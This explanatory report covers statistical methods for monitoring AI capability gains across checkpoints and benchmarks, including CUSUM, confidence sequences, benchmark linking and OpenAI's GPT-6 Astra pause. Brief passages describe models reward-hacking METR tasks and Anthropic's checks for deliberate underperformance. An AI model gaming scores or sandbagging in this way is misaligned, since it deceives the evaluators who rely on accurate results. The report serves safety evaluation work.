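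The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate among the tests. To keep the total at 5% over 26 tests, each test must use a rate of about 0.19%. This raises the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to about 3.10 and roughly doubles the number of questions needed, from about 1,300 to about 2,600 for detecting a 3-point gain on repeated questions. Kotawala gives a similar multiple, 2.11, for 40 comparisons.

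A developer could instead repeat the test on fresh questions after each alarm and act only if the second test also raises an alarm. The chance of a confirmed false alarm in half a year would then be about 6%. But if each test had an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, both would detect it only 64% of the time. The developer could test again the following week, so this may be a reasonable tradeoff if a week's delay is safe. Each repeat also takes staff time.

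These calculations assume that the tests are independent, which they aren't if the developer compares every week's score with the same earlier run. If that run happened to score 4 points too low, every later test would seem to show a gain of about 4 points, and repeating the test against the same run would not reveal the mistake. A developer that plans to use a baseline for months should therefore measure it with far more questions or attempts than a normal weekly test.

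### Slow gains and the cumulative sum

Frequent tests can also miss a gain because each step is small. Suppose a model starts at 50% and improves by one point a week, and each weekly test uses 625 fresh questions. Each score then has a standard error of 2 points, and the difference between two consecutive scores has to be at least 5.5 points to be significant. A one-point improvement would trigger an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a model that hadn't improved. If the developer compared each test only with the one before it, the model could gain 26 points in half a year with little more chance of an alarm than an unchanged model.

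Comparing each score with a fixed, well-measured baseline solves most of this problem. The score then has to be only 3.9 points above 50%, which the model would typically reach after about four weeks. Anthropic's old policy compared effective compute with the last fully tested model instead of the previous release for the same reason.

A fixed baseline still treats each score separately, so it ignores a series of results that are all slightly high. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up such results. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. For a test that looks only for increases, the rule is:

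S₀ = 0

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

After each test t, the tester adds xₜ − μ₀ − k to a running sum, where xₜ is the score, μ₀ is the baseline and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. The allowance is usually half the gain that the tester wants to detect. The sum never falls below zero, and the tester raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit, h.

The table uses made-up scores with a baseline of 50 points, an allowance of 1 and a limit of 8.

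| Test | Score | Change from the last test | Points above baseline | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 49 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 52 | +3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 53 | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 52 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 53 | +1 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 52 | −1 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 | 53 | +1 | 3 | 9 |

No score differs from the previous one by as much as 5.5 points, and none is as much as 3.9 points above the baseline, so neither of the simpler rules would raise an alarm. But the cumulative sum passes 8 at the eighth test. It also gives a rough date for the change, which is usually taken to be the last test at which the sum was zero (*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, 2026). Here that is test 2.

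By a standard approximation, these settings would produce a false alarm about once every 340 weekly tests (six and a half years) if the model never changed. They would take about eight tests on average to detect a sudden, lasting gain of 2 points. Lowering the alarm limit would shorten this delay but cause more false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that there are lower bounds on the delay for any detector, and that CUSUM approaches them in the long run.

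CUSUM is sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the model's true score at the start was 51% instead of 50%, the extra point would cancel the allowance, and false alarms would come about once in 27 tests. An error of that size would not be unusual if the developer had measured the baseline with a single 625-question test. CUSUM can also be slower than a simple comparison when a model improves suddenly. A 5-point jump would typically be significant on the first test when compared with the fixed baseline, but the CUSUM sum would take about three tests to pass 8. A developer can use both rules, though this will produce a few more false alarms.

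A developer could let the baseline move with recent scores so that expected improvements don't keep setting off alarms. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports simulations of groups of AI agents in which fixed baselines flagged legitimate learning, while moving baselines missed agents that changed slowly enough. For capability monitoring, the baseline should move only after a full evaluation has shown that the new level is safe.

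### Confidence sequences

A 95% confidence interval will contain the true score in 95% of tests if the tester chooses the number of questions in advance and calculates the interval once. In practice, testers may watch the results arrive and stop when the answer looks clear. Each look gives them another opportunity to mistake noise for a real difference. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 questions and checked their ranking 200 times during each run. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. With a single planned look, they did so in less than 4%.

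A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, usually one after each question. The chance that even one of them misses the true value is at most 5%, so the tester can check the results as often as necessary and stop at any time.

One way to construct such a guarantee is to imagine a gambler who bets that a new version of a model is better than the old one. The gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction λ of it on every question. Let dₜ be 1 if only the new version answers question t correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The gambler's money W then changes like this:

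Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ · (1 + λdₜ)

If the questions are a random sample and the new version is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable. The chance that a starting stake of one unit ever grows to 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality. At the 5% level, the tester can declare a gain when the stake reaches 20 units. On a fixed benchmark, the questions have to come in random order, and Khosravi and Huo adjust each bet for the results already seen.

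Suppose again that 9% of answers improve and 6% get worse. The gambler's best stake is then a fifth of the money, which would reach 20 units after about 1,000 questions on average. If the gambler staked half, the money would tend to shrink even though the model had improved. A tester doesn't know the best stake in advance, so Khosravi and Huo split the money among five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%. To build a confidence sequence for a single model's score, the tester runs similar bets against every possible score and keeps the scores that no gambler has yet ruled out.

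A test that allows checking results at any time needs more questions to detect the same gain. Kotawala calculated that it needed 2.15 times as many on MMLU-Pro. One gap of 1.88 points had a p-value of 0.00006 in a standard paired test but did not pass the stricter threshold that checking at any time requires. Khosravi and Huo found a smaller disadvantage when comparing rankings. Halfway through the questions, their method confirmed about as many differences as the strongest standard method, or more, on five of six benchmarks, but standard methods confirmed more at earlier planned checks.

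Stopping early can reduce the amount of testing needed. Khosravi and Huo determined whether each of 395 models was in the top three using only 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation, because most of the models were far from the top. Stopping early would save much less in a weekly test of two similar versions. Their method also needs a fixed set of models from the start, so a developer couldn't add each new checkpoint to the same analysis.

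### Use in language-model evaluation

Most recent research on confidence sequences for language models aims to make a single evaluation cheaper. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions for a new model, but found that choosing questions at random sometimes worked better. *CELEUS* (2026) combines selective sampling with predictions for the remaining questions, and reached a target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than other methods. It needs the model's answers to every question before choosing which to grade, so it could save a lot of money where experts have to mark the answers, but little where running the model is the main expense, as in a long hacking task.

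Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that developers should use change detection to monitor deployed systems. Xie's examples include refusals, false statements and how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so the proposal mostly concerns how models behave. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classic methods such as CUSUM usually need the results before a change to follow a known or simple pattern, which is impractical for free text. Its alternative learns from past data how to bet on a change. Tests with right or wrong answers are easier to monitor, because the standard error formula already describes most of their noise.

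Few published studies apply change detection to capability gains, and those that do mostly look for changes after the fact. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used CUSUM and a related method to find the training checkpoint at which a model began to distinguish good sentences from bad ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied CUSUM to a measure of how closely models' scores on four benchmarks moved together, and found a change in early 2024. The paper notes that successive values of this measure shared almost all their data, which makes the result harder to interpret. Neither study provides a tested alarm rule for dangerous capabilities, so a developer would have to set its own limits and check them on past models.

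Large-scale live monitoring does exist for a simpler question, whether a company has changed the model behind its online service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. With over half a million checks, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced more than 25,000 false alarms, so the researchers reported a change only if the result was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. Their method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to a single piece of text, and it cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for one based on benchmark questions. It doesn't measure whether a model has become more capable, but an outside evaluator could use it to decide when to run a test that does.

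## Keeping scores comparable when tests change

A cumulative sum can show that scores have risen, but the rise may come from a change in the test rather than in the model. A developer that wants to follow a capability for years needs a stable test, but AI tests rarely stay the same. Models reach the top score, questions leak into training data, evaluators find faulty questions, and organisations replace old tasks with harder ones. Any of these can raise scores when capability hasn't improved, or hide an improvement that has occurred.

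### How tests wear out

A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. According to Epoch AI, this usually happens within one to three years. For example, when people first compared Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, many of the hacking benchmarks were nearly saturated, so the models looked similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a large gap between the two models after adding newer, harder benchmarks.

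A test can saturate well below 100% if some of its questions are faulty. In ExploitGym, a model is given 898 known software vulnerabilities and has to use each one to run its own code. The benchmark's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow this. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as full marks, so a raw score of 52% counts as 80%. In CyberGym, a model has to crash a program through a described weakness, but about 5% of the descriptions are too vague. Epoch AI treats 95% as full marks but suspects that the true ceiling is lower, because the instructions don't make clear that the model must use the weakness described.

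Benchmarks in other fields have needed similar attention. OpenAI has audited SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and Epoch AI has issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A corrected set is a new test, even if it keeps its name. Suppose a model answered 40 of 100 questions correctly, and 20 of the questions it missed turn out to have wrong official answers. The model scored 50% on the 80 sound questions, so a later model that scores 50% on the corrected set has not improved on it. Evaluators can make this adjustment only if they kept the results for each question.

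Leaked questions are harder to identify. METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Training on leaked answers could cause such a drop, but METR suspects that it mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's result. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks, and the model also did well on similar problems elsewhere. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

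### Joining tests on one scale

A developer that replaces a saturated test can't subtract an old score from a new one, because 60% on a hard test may be a better result than 90% on an easy one. Schools have the same problem when students take different exams. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, solves it by estimating the students' abilities and the exams' difficulty together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a simplified version to AI models:

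score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

A hypothetical example has four models and two tests. Test A is old and easy, and test B is its harder replacement. Only models Q and R took both.

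| Model | Score on test A | Score on test B | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – | 0 |
| Q | 73% | 5% | 1 |
| R | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| S | – | 88% | 3.5 |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the evaluator must choose them. Here, test A is given a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Based on their test A scores, Q's ability is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and R's is about 2. For test B, the left side of the straight-line formula is −2.9 for Q and −1.0 for R. It rises by about 2 for one unit of ability, so test B has a slope of about 2. The line reaches zero at an ability of 2.5, which is the test's difficulty. S scored 88% on test B, so its ability is 2.5 + 2/2, or 3.5.

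On the joint scale, ability rose by 2 from P to R and by 1.5 from R to S. Either test alone would be misleading. S's expected score on test A is 97%, so the gains there would be 38 points and then 9, and progress would seem to have nearly stopped. P's expected score on test B is about 1%, so the gains there would be 26 points and then 61, and progress would seem to have sped up.

The link depends on the models that took both tests. If Q had scored 8% on test B instead of 5%, S's estimated ability would be about 4.1, and the gain from R to S would be 2.1 instead of 1.5. If no model had taken both tests, the evaluator could not have joined them this way. Before retiring a test, a developer should run several older models or saved checkpoints on the replacement, choosing ones that score well away from 0% and 100% on both.

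Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. On their scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The formula predicted scores fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. They thought the formula probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet. A developer that has just introduced a very hard test should expect the same problem.

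The time horizon links tasks by how long people take to do them, so no model needs to have taken both tests. It works less well for a benchmark that publishes only an overall score, because METR then has to assume a typical slope and work backwards to the horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that this can cause large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length.

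### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
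|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The steeper benchmark gives a clearer signal over a shorter range. When a model scores about 50% on ARC-AGI, one more ECI point adds roughly 5 percentage points to its score. At 97%, it adds only about 0.6 percentage points. A screening test with a steep slope is therefore sensitive for a while and then needs replacing, while one with a shallow slope lasts longer but needs more questions to detect the same gain.

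Each update recalculates the whole index, so a model's value may shift slightly even without a new test, as Epoch AI notes. If a developer sets an alarm at 3 points above the last fully tested model, it should take that model's value and the new model's value from the same calculation. Values from different versions of the index may not be comparable. Anthropic's own version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation. Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because too few results connect the internal and public benchmarks.

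Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale could detect a sudden change in the pace of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the pace had not changed, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They suggest using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. In the real data, they found that the annual gain nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units.

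*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* questions whether such distances mean much. It compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. It also suggests that the apparent acceleration in 2024 could be an artefact of measurement, because developers' models and the benchmarks used to test them influence each other. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. But a different formula could stretch parts of the scale without changing the order of the models. This is a serious problem for a safety buffer, which depends on distances, but a smaller one for an alarm that only has to detect whether a new version is better than the old one.

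### Breaks in a series

Revising an index can raise scores in a way that looks like progress. Improvado, a marketing software company, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, puts the same model at about 57 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 5 points higher, at about 62. Comparing 62 with the older 53 would suggest a gain of 9 points, but 4 of those points appear to come from a revision of the index.

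METR's break came from a mistake in its analysis, which it corrected in March 2026. When fitting the curves behind its time horizons, METR had included a penalty that made them slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models, as METR explained. The effect of the slope is easiest to see in a hypothetical model that succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. If b is the slope, then:

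50% horizon = 2 hours · 4^(1/b)

A slope of 1 gives a horizon of 8 hours, and a slope of 0.9 gives 9.3 hours. The model is equally good at two-hour tasks in both cases, but the shallower curve only falls to 50% on longer tasks.

A developer that mixed results from before and after the correction could miss a real gain. Suppose an old model had a horizon of 10 hours before the correction and 8 hours after it. A new model with a corrected horizon of 9 hours would be better than the old one, but would look worse next to the uncorrected 10 hours. METR's 89-day doubling time, from January 2026, predates the correction. If the correction lowered the newest models' horizons by 20% and didn't change those of models from two years earlier, the doubling time would become about 93 days. The correction therefore matters more for comparing two recent models than for the long-term trend.

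A model's time horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve was steeper without those failures. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A developer that watched only the 50% horizon could mistake greater reliability on short tasks for a loss of ability. It should also look at the 80% horizon and the success rates for tasks of different lengths.

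### The ceiling of METR's tasks

METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours and none that take more than 30 hours. METR had measured how long people took on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It later judged that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed as 16 hours could take 4 hours or 64. The longest estimates are probably too high on average, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

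To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends mainly on the shape of the curve beyond the data. METR issued its warning about values above 16 hours when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Above 16 hours, the suite might not clearly distinguish a model from one that can do tasks twice as long. A developer should treat a result in this range as a lower bound and not take a series of them as evidence that progress has stopped.

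Near a test's ceiling, a few attempts can also change the result a lot. METR checks for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. It gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks, with four honest successes, three cheats and three failures. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 57% if they are left out and 70% if they count as successes. A developer should apply the same rule to every version, because changing the rule could raise the score by 30 points without any change in the model.

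The 16-hour warning applied to the suite METR used before it added longer tasks in November 2026. METR would need results for some models on both the old and new tasks to check how closely the new horizons continue the old series.

### A general index and dangerous skills

A single index is useful if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI found that they usually are. It compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the same models, using a measure on which 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 overall and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But a large new model tends to beat a small old one at almost everything, which could account for much of this agreement. The agreement doesn't show that fine-tuning a model for one purpose will improve all its skills.

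Models can rank differently in different fields. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A high ECI doesn't show that a model can do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two with the highest ECI, met its standard for an employee.

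The main weakness of an index for safety is that it can stay almost flat while one dangerous skill rises. Suppose a developer averages 40 tests equally, one of which measures hacking. If a model's hacking score rises from 20% to 80% and its other scores don't change, the average rises by only 1.5 points. The general ECI could miss such a gain altogether, because it includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

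Epoch AI therefore built a separate Cyber-ECI, which used about fifteen benchmarks in June 2026. On this measure, the version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI noted that an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, so much of the lead appeared between two versions of the same model. A developer that tested only the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated the released model.

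Domain-specific indices can show a sudden jump like this one, but not a long-term difference in pace, because Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall rate as the general index. If models improved at mathematics twice as fast as at everything else for several years, the mathematics index would not show it.

AISI's cyber measurements don't have this limitation, because they don't depend on the pace of progress in other fields. They include the task lengths and simulated attacks described earlier, as well as hacking challenges at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. The harder challenges can still show progress after models have mastered the easier ones. These measurements cover only cyber capabilities, so a developer would need a separate series for biological weapons or any other danger.

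Even a domain index can leave out important results. The April version of Mythos Preview succeeded three times on the Cooling Tower range, but Epoch AI could not include those successes in the Cyber-ECI because AISI did not publish the average number of steps the model completed there. A developer relying on the index alone would have missed the first successful attack on that range. Developers should track their most dangerous tasks individually and investigate the first success on any of them, even if the index has barely moved.

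## Testing during training and internal use

A developer can test for dangerous abilities before a model is finished, using the checkpoints it saves during training, and can keep testing once its own staff start using the model. Both kinds of testing shorten the detection delay, which is the time between a model crossing a threshold and the developer finding out. But an unfinished model is harder to test well, and a warning during training helps only if someone has the power to act on it.

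### How checkpoint testing works

A large developer has many training runs under way, and most will never produce a model near the frontier. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers set a minimum amount of computation below which a model can skip dangerous-capability assessments, unless it has a specialised purpose, such as working with biological sequences. Above the minimum, researchers and evaluators often look together for signs that a run could produce a large jump in capability, such as a major algorithmic improvement or a plan to launch the model at the top of the company's range.

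The developer then chooses which checkpoints to test. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) describes tests on several checkpoints from different points in training and on the version it planned to release. Some checkpoints had gone through broad safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions, which lacked safeguards and harmlessness training and so rarely refused requests.

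Evaluators can help an early checkpoint follow instructions by briefly fine-tuning a copy of it or by putting worked examples in the prompt. They should use the same method for every checkpoint, since a better fine-tuning method would otherwise look like a gain from the training run. Perplexity, the measure of text prediction described earlier, needs no such preparation, but it gives little information about any one dangerous ability.

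Most of the tests are automated because evaluators have to repeat them often. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tracking perplexity and scores on benchmarks that the new model won't saturate, and notes that the best indicators may differ between runs. Evaluators compare the results with the pattern from earlier models. If progress looks normal, the model goes through the usual assessments on the usual timetable. A large jump in a dangerous field may call for immediate investigation. If further tests confirm the jump, it may also call for stronger security for the rest of the run or tighter limits on who can use the model. By April 2025, some developers had begun to build dashboards showing these indicators in real time, but the Forum did not consider them established practice.

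Testing several checkpoints also creates a statistical problem if the developer reports the highest score, as a cautious one might. If five checkpoints are equally capable and each score has an independent standard error of 3.5 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. This is acceptable if the aim is to avoid underestimating the model, but comparing that score with a single result from an older model would tend to overstate progress.

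A drop in scores between checkpoints also needs an explanation. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic manually checked cases in which scores dropped a lot from earlier checkpoints to later ones. It also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade a sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance. Some of the transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots. Researchers reviewed the suspicious cases and found no explicit examples of deliberate underperformance. However, a sample can miss rare cases, and the grader was another of Anthropic's models.

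The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers keep their evaluators separate from the teams that build the models. Some also separate the evaluators from the people who make the final decision, so that the evaluators aren't directly under pressure to finish a project. The decision-makers need enough authority to stop a training run as well as a release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

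### Smooth and sudden gains

If capability rises smoothly, checkpoint tests can be far apart because each result helps predict the next. But a sudden gain could take a model from harmless to dangerous between two tests.

The dispute over sudden gains began with comparisons between models of different sizes. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did about as well as chance and larger ones did much better, and called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring method had produced most of the jumps. They found that more than 92% of the apparent cases in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, were scored with one of two measures that give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

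The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the model must get them all right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. The completion rate rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. An evaluator who counted only completed tasks would see almost no successes and then a rapid rise, even though the model's success rate per step had improved steadily.

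A jump in scores can still signal danger even when all-or-nothing scoring explains it. Someone attacking a computer network may need every step to work, so the all-or-nothing score better reflects the danger, while scoring individual steps gives earlier warning. The Frontier Model Forum mentions partial credit and tasks of graduated difficulty for the same reason. Scoring doesn't explain every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until a model's pre-training loss fell below a certain level, even on smoother measures.

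Evidence suggests that AI improves gradually at ordinary work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers, who judged how well AI performed text-based tasks from their own jobs. Across more than 3,000 tasks, they found little evidence of abrupt surges on small sets of tasks. However, the study did not cover dangerous tasks or compare checkpoints of a single model. AISI's results for two versions of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that a model can change considerably late in its development.

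DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a training curve for R1-Zero, a model it trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone. According to DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature*, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over about 10,400 training steps. Most of the rise was fairly steady, but the score jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's answers.

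A developer could have planned a test at that point, because it had planned the change. Developers should therefore test checkpoints just before and soon after any planned change to answer length, tools or the mix of tasks, as well as at regular intervals. The curve is from one model and a competition with only 30 problems, so it can't show whether abilities in biology or hacking would rise as steadily.

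Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tried to predict such curves in a 2025 paper on scaling reinforcement learning. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by a single AI chip. They fitted the model's success rate R to the computation C with this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling that training approaches, M is the amount of computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

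The formula also shows how to space the tests. In a made-up run, the success rate starts at 20% and approaches 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The table shows when a developer would have to test to find a gain of 8 percentage points each time.

| Success rate at the test | GPU-hours since the start | GPU-hours since the last test |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 36% | 6,700 | 4,200 |
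| 44% | 15,000 | 8,300 |
| 52% | 40,000 | 25,000 |

With a test every 10,000 GPU-hours, the first test would show a success rate of 40%, and half of the possible gain would already have happened. Between 40,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the success rate would rise by only about 1 point. Regular intervals would therefore allow too much change between tests early in the run and use up evaluators' time later on.

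A developer can also use a predicted curve to decide when to test, starting a full evaluation early if a checkpoint scores well above the forecast. But Khatri and colleagues made their predictions mainly for problems similar to those in training, with answers that a computer could check. They also found that a method could look better in small runs but have a lower ceiling in large ones. The Frontier Model Forum considers it difficult to extrapolate a model's final abilities from early snapshots, so a low forecast for a dangerous skill is a weak reason to skip a test.

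### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

Tests before release recently changed how OpenAI developed GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found or announced | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| August 6 | After a few days of internal tests and with expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level | – |
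| August 7 | It published the preliminary finding | To pause internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter requirements, and to test further |
| August 18 | It reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To keep its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold during smaller runs and evaluations |
| August 28 | The new requirements for the large run were in place | To restart it |
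| September 1 | Further tests confirmed the Critical level | To release Astra soon, but limit access to its most advanced hacking abilities |
| September 3 | It published Astra's system card | To begin the release |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. This was the most important decision, and OpenAI made it before it was sure, acting on "cannot rule out" and accepting the risk of a false alarm. Waiting for confirmation would have delayed the restrictions by 25 days. The later result was consistent with the warning, but a single case can't show how often such warnings are right.

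Checkpoint testing was only one reason for the delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI later linked the two-week pause directly to that incident.

OpenAI also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra, so the evaluation of one model affected the training of the next. But in its August 7 announcement, OpenAI did not say when during training Astra had first gained these abilities, or give scores for earlier checkpoints. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how long the abilities went undetected, or whether more frequent tests would have found them sooner.

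### Internal use before release

OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company never plans to release it. A test just before release would come too late to trigger those safeguards. How late a developer can test depends on how the harm could occur.

| Danger | When it can begin | Latest useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Many novices misuse the model | At wide release | Before release |
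| A skilled group steals the weights | As soon as a dangerous checkpoint exists | During training |
| The model takes harmful actions on its own | When it first gets tools | Before that training run or internal use |
| The model greatly speeds up AI research | When researchers start to rely on it | Before broad internal use |

The Frontier Model Forum similarly considers it reasonable to wait until closer to release to assess misuse by people with few resources, because such misuse usually requires wide access. But it warns that autonomy, deception and abilities useful to sophisticated adversaries could pose risks earlier.

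Internal use also makes the next model arrive sooner. Suppose a company spends four months using an unreleased model to improve its training methods, then tests the model for release and finds that it can automate much of AI research. The company can still withhold the model from customers, but the next model may already be in training with methods that this one helped develop.

Companies have not always tested in this order. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported that outside evaluators finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Another said that all outside evaluations of cyber-offence, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) took place before such deployment. Both answers are self-reported and date from mid-2025, so they may not describe current practice.

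For Astra, OpenAI introduced an evaluation that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company then restricted use for a period before making Astra models more broadly available internally as coding agents. The evaluation tested alignment, or whether the model behaves as intended, so it did not replace a capability test. But a developer could run a capability test at the same point and complete its slower parts during the restricted period.

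Developers can shorten the test by comparing a new model with an existing one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risks the company had already assessed. This approach works best when the older model has been in use for some time and has caused no serious problems. It doesn't work for the strongest internal model, because there is nothing stronger to compare it with.

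### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Tests can show that a model can do a research task, but not how much of a company's research it does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Models scored about 20% in 2024 and saturated the benchmark 15 months later, but Anthropic notes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

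According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become saturated by the time of its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic therefore had to use other evidence, including a survey of how staff used its models, to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. It criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

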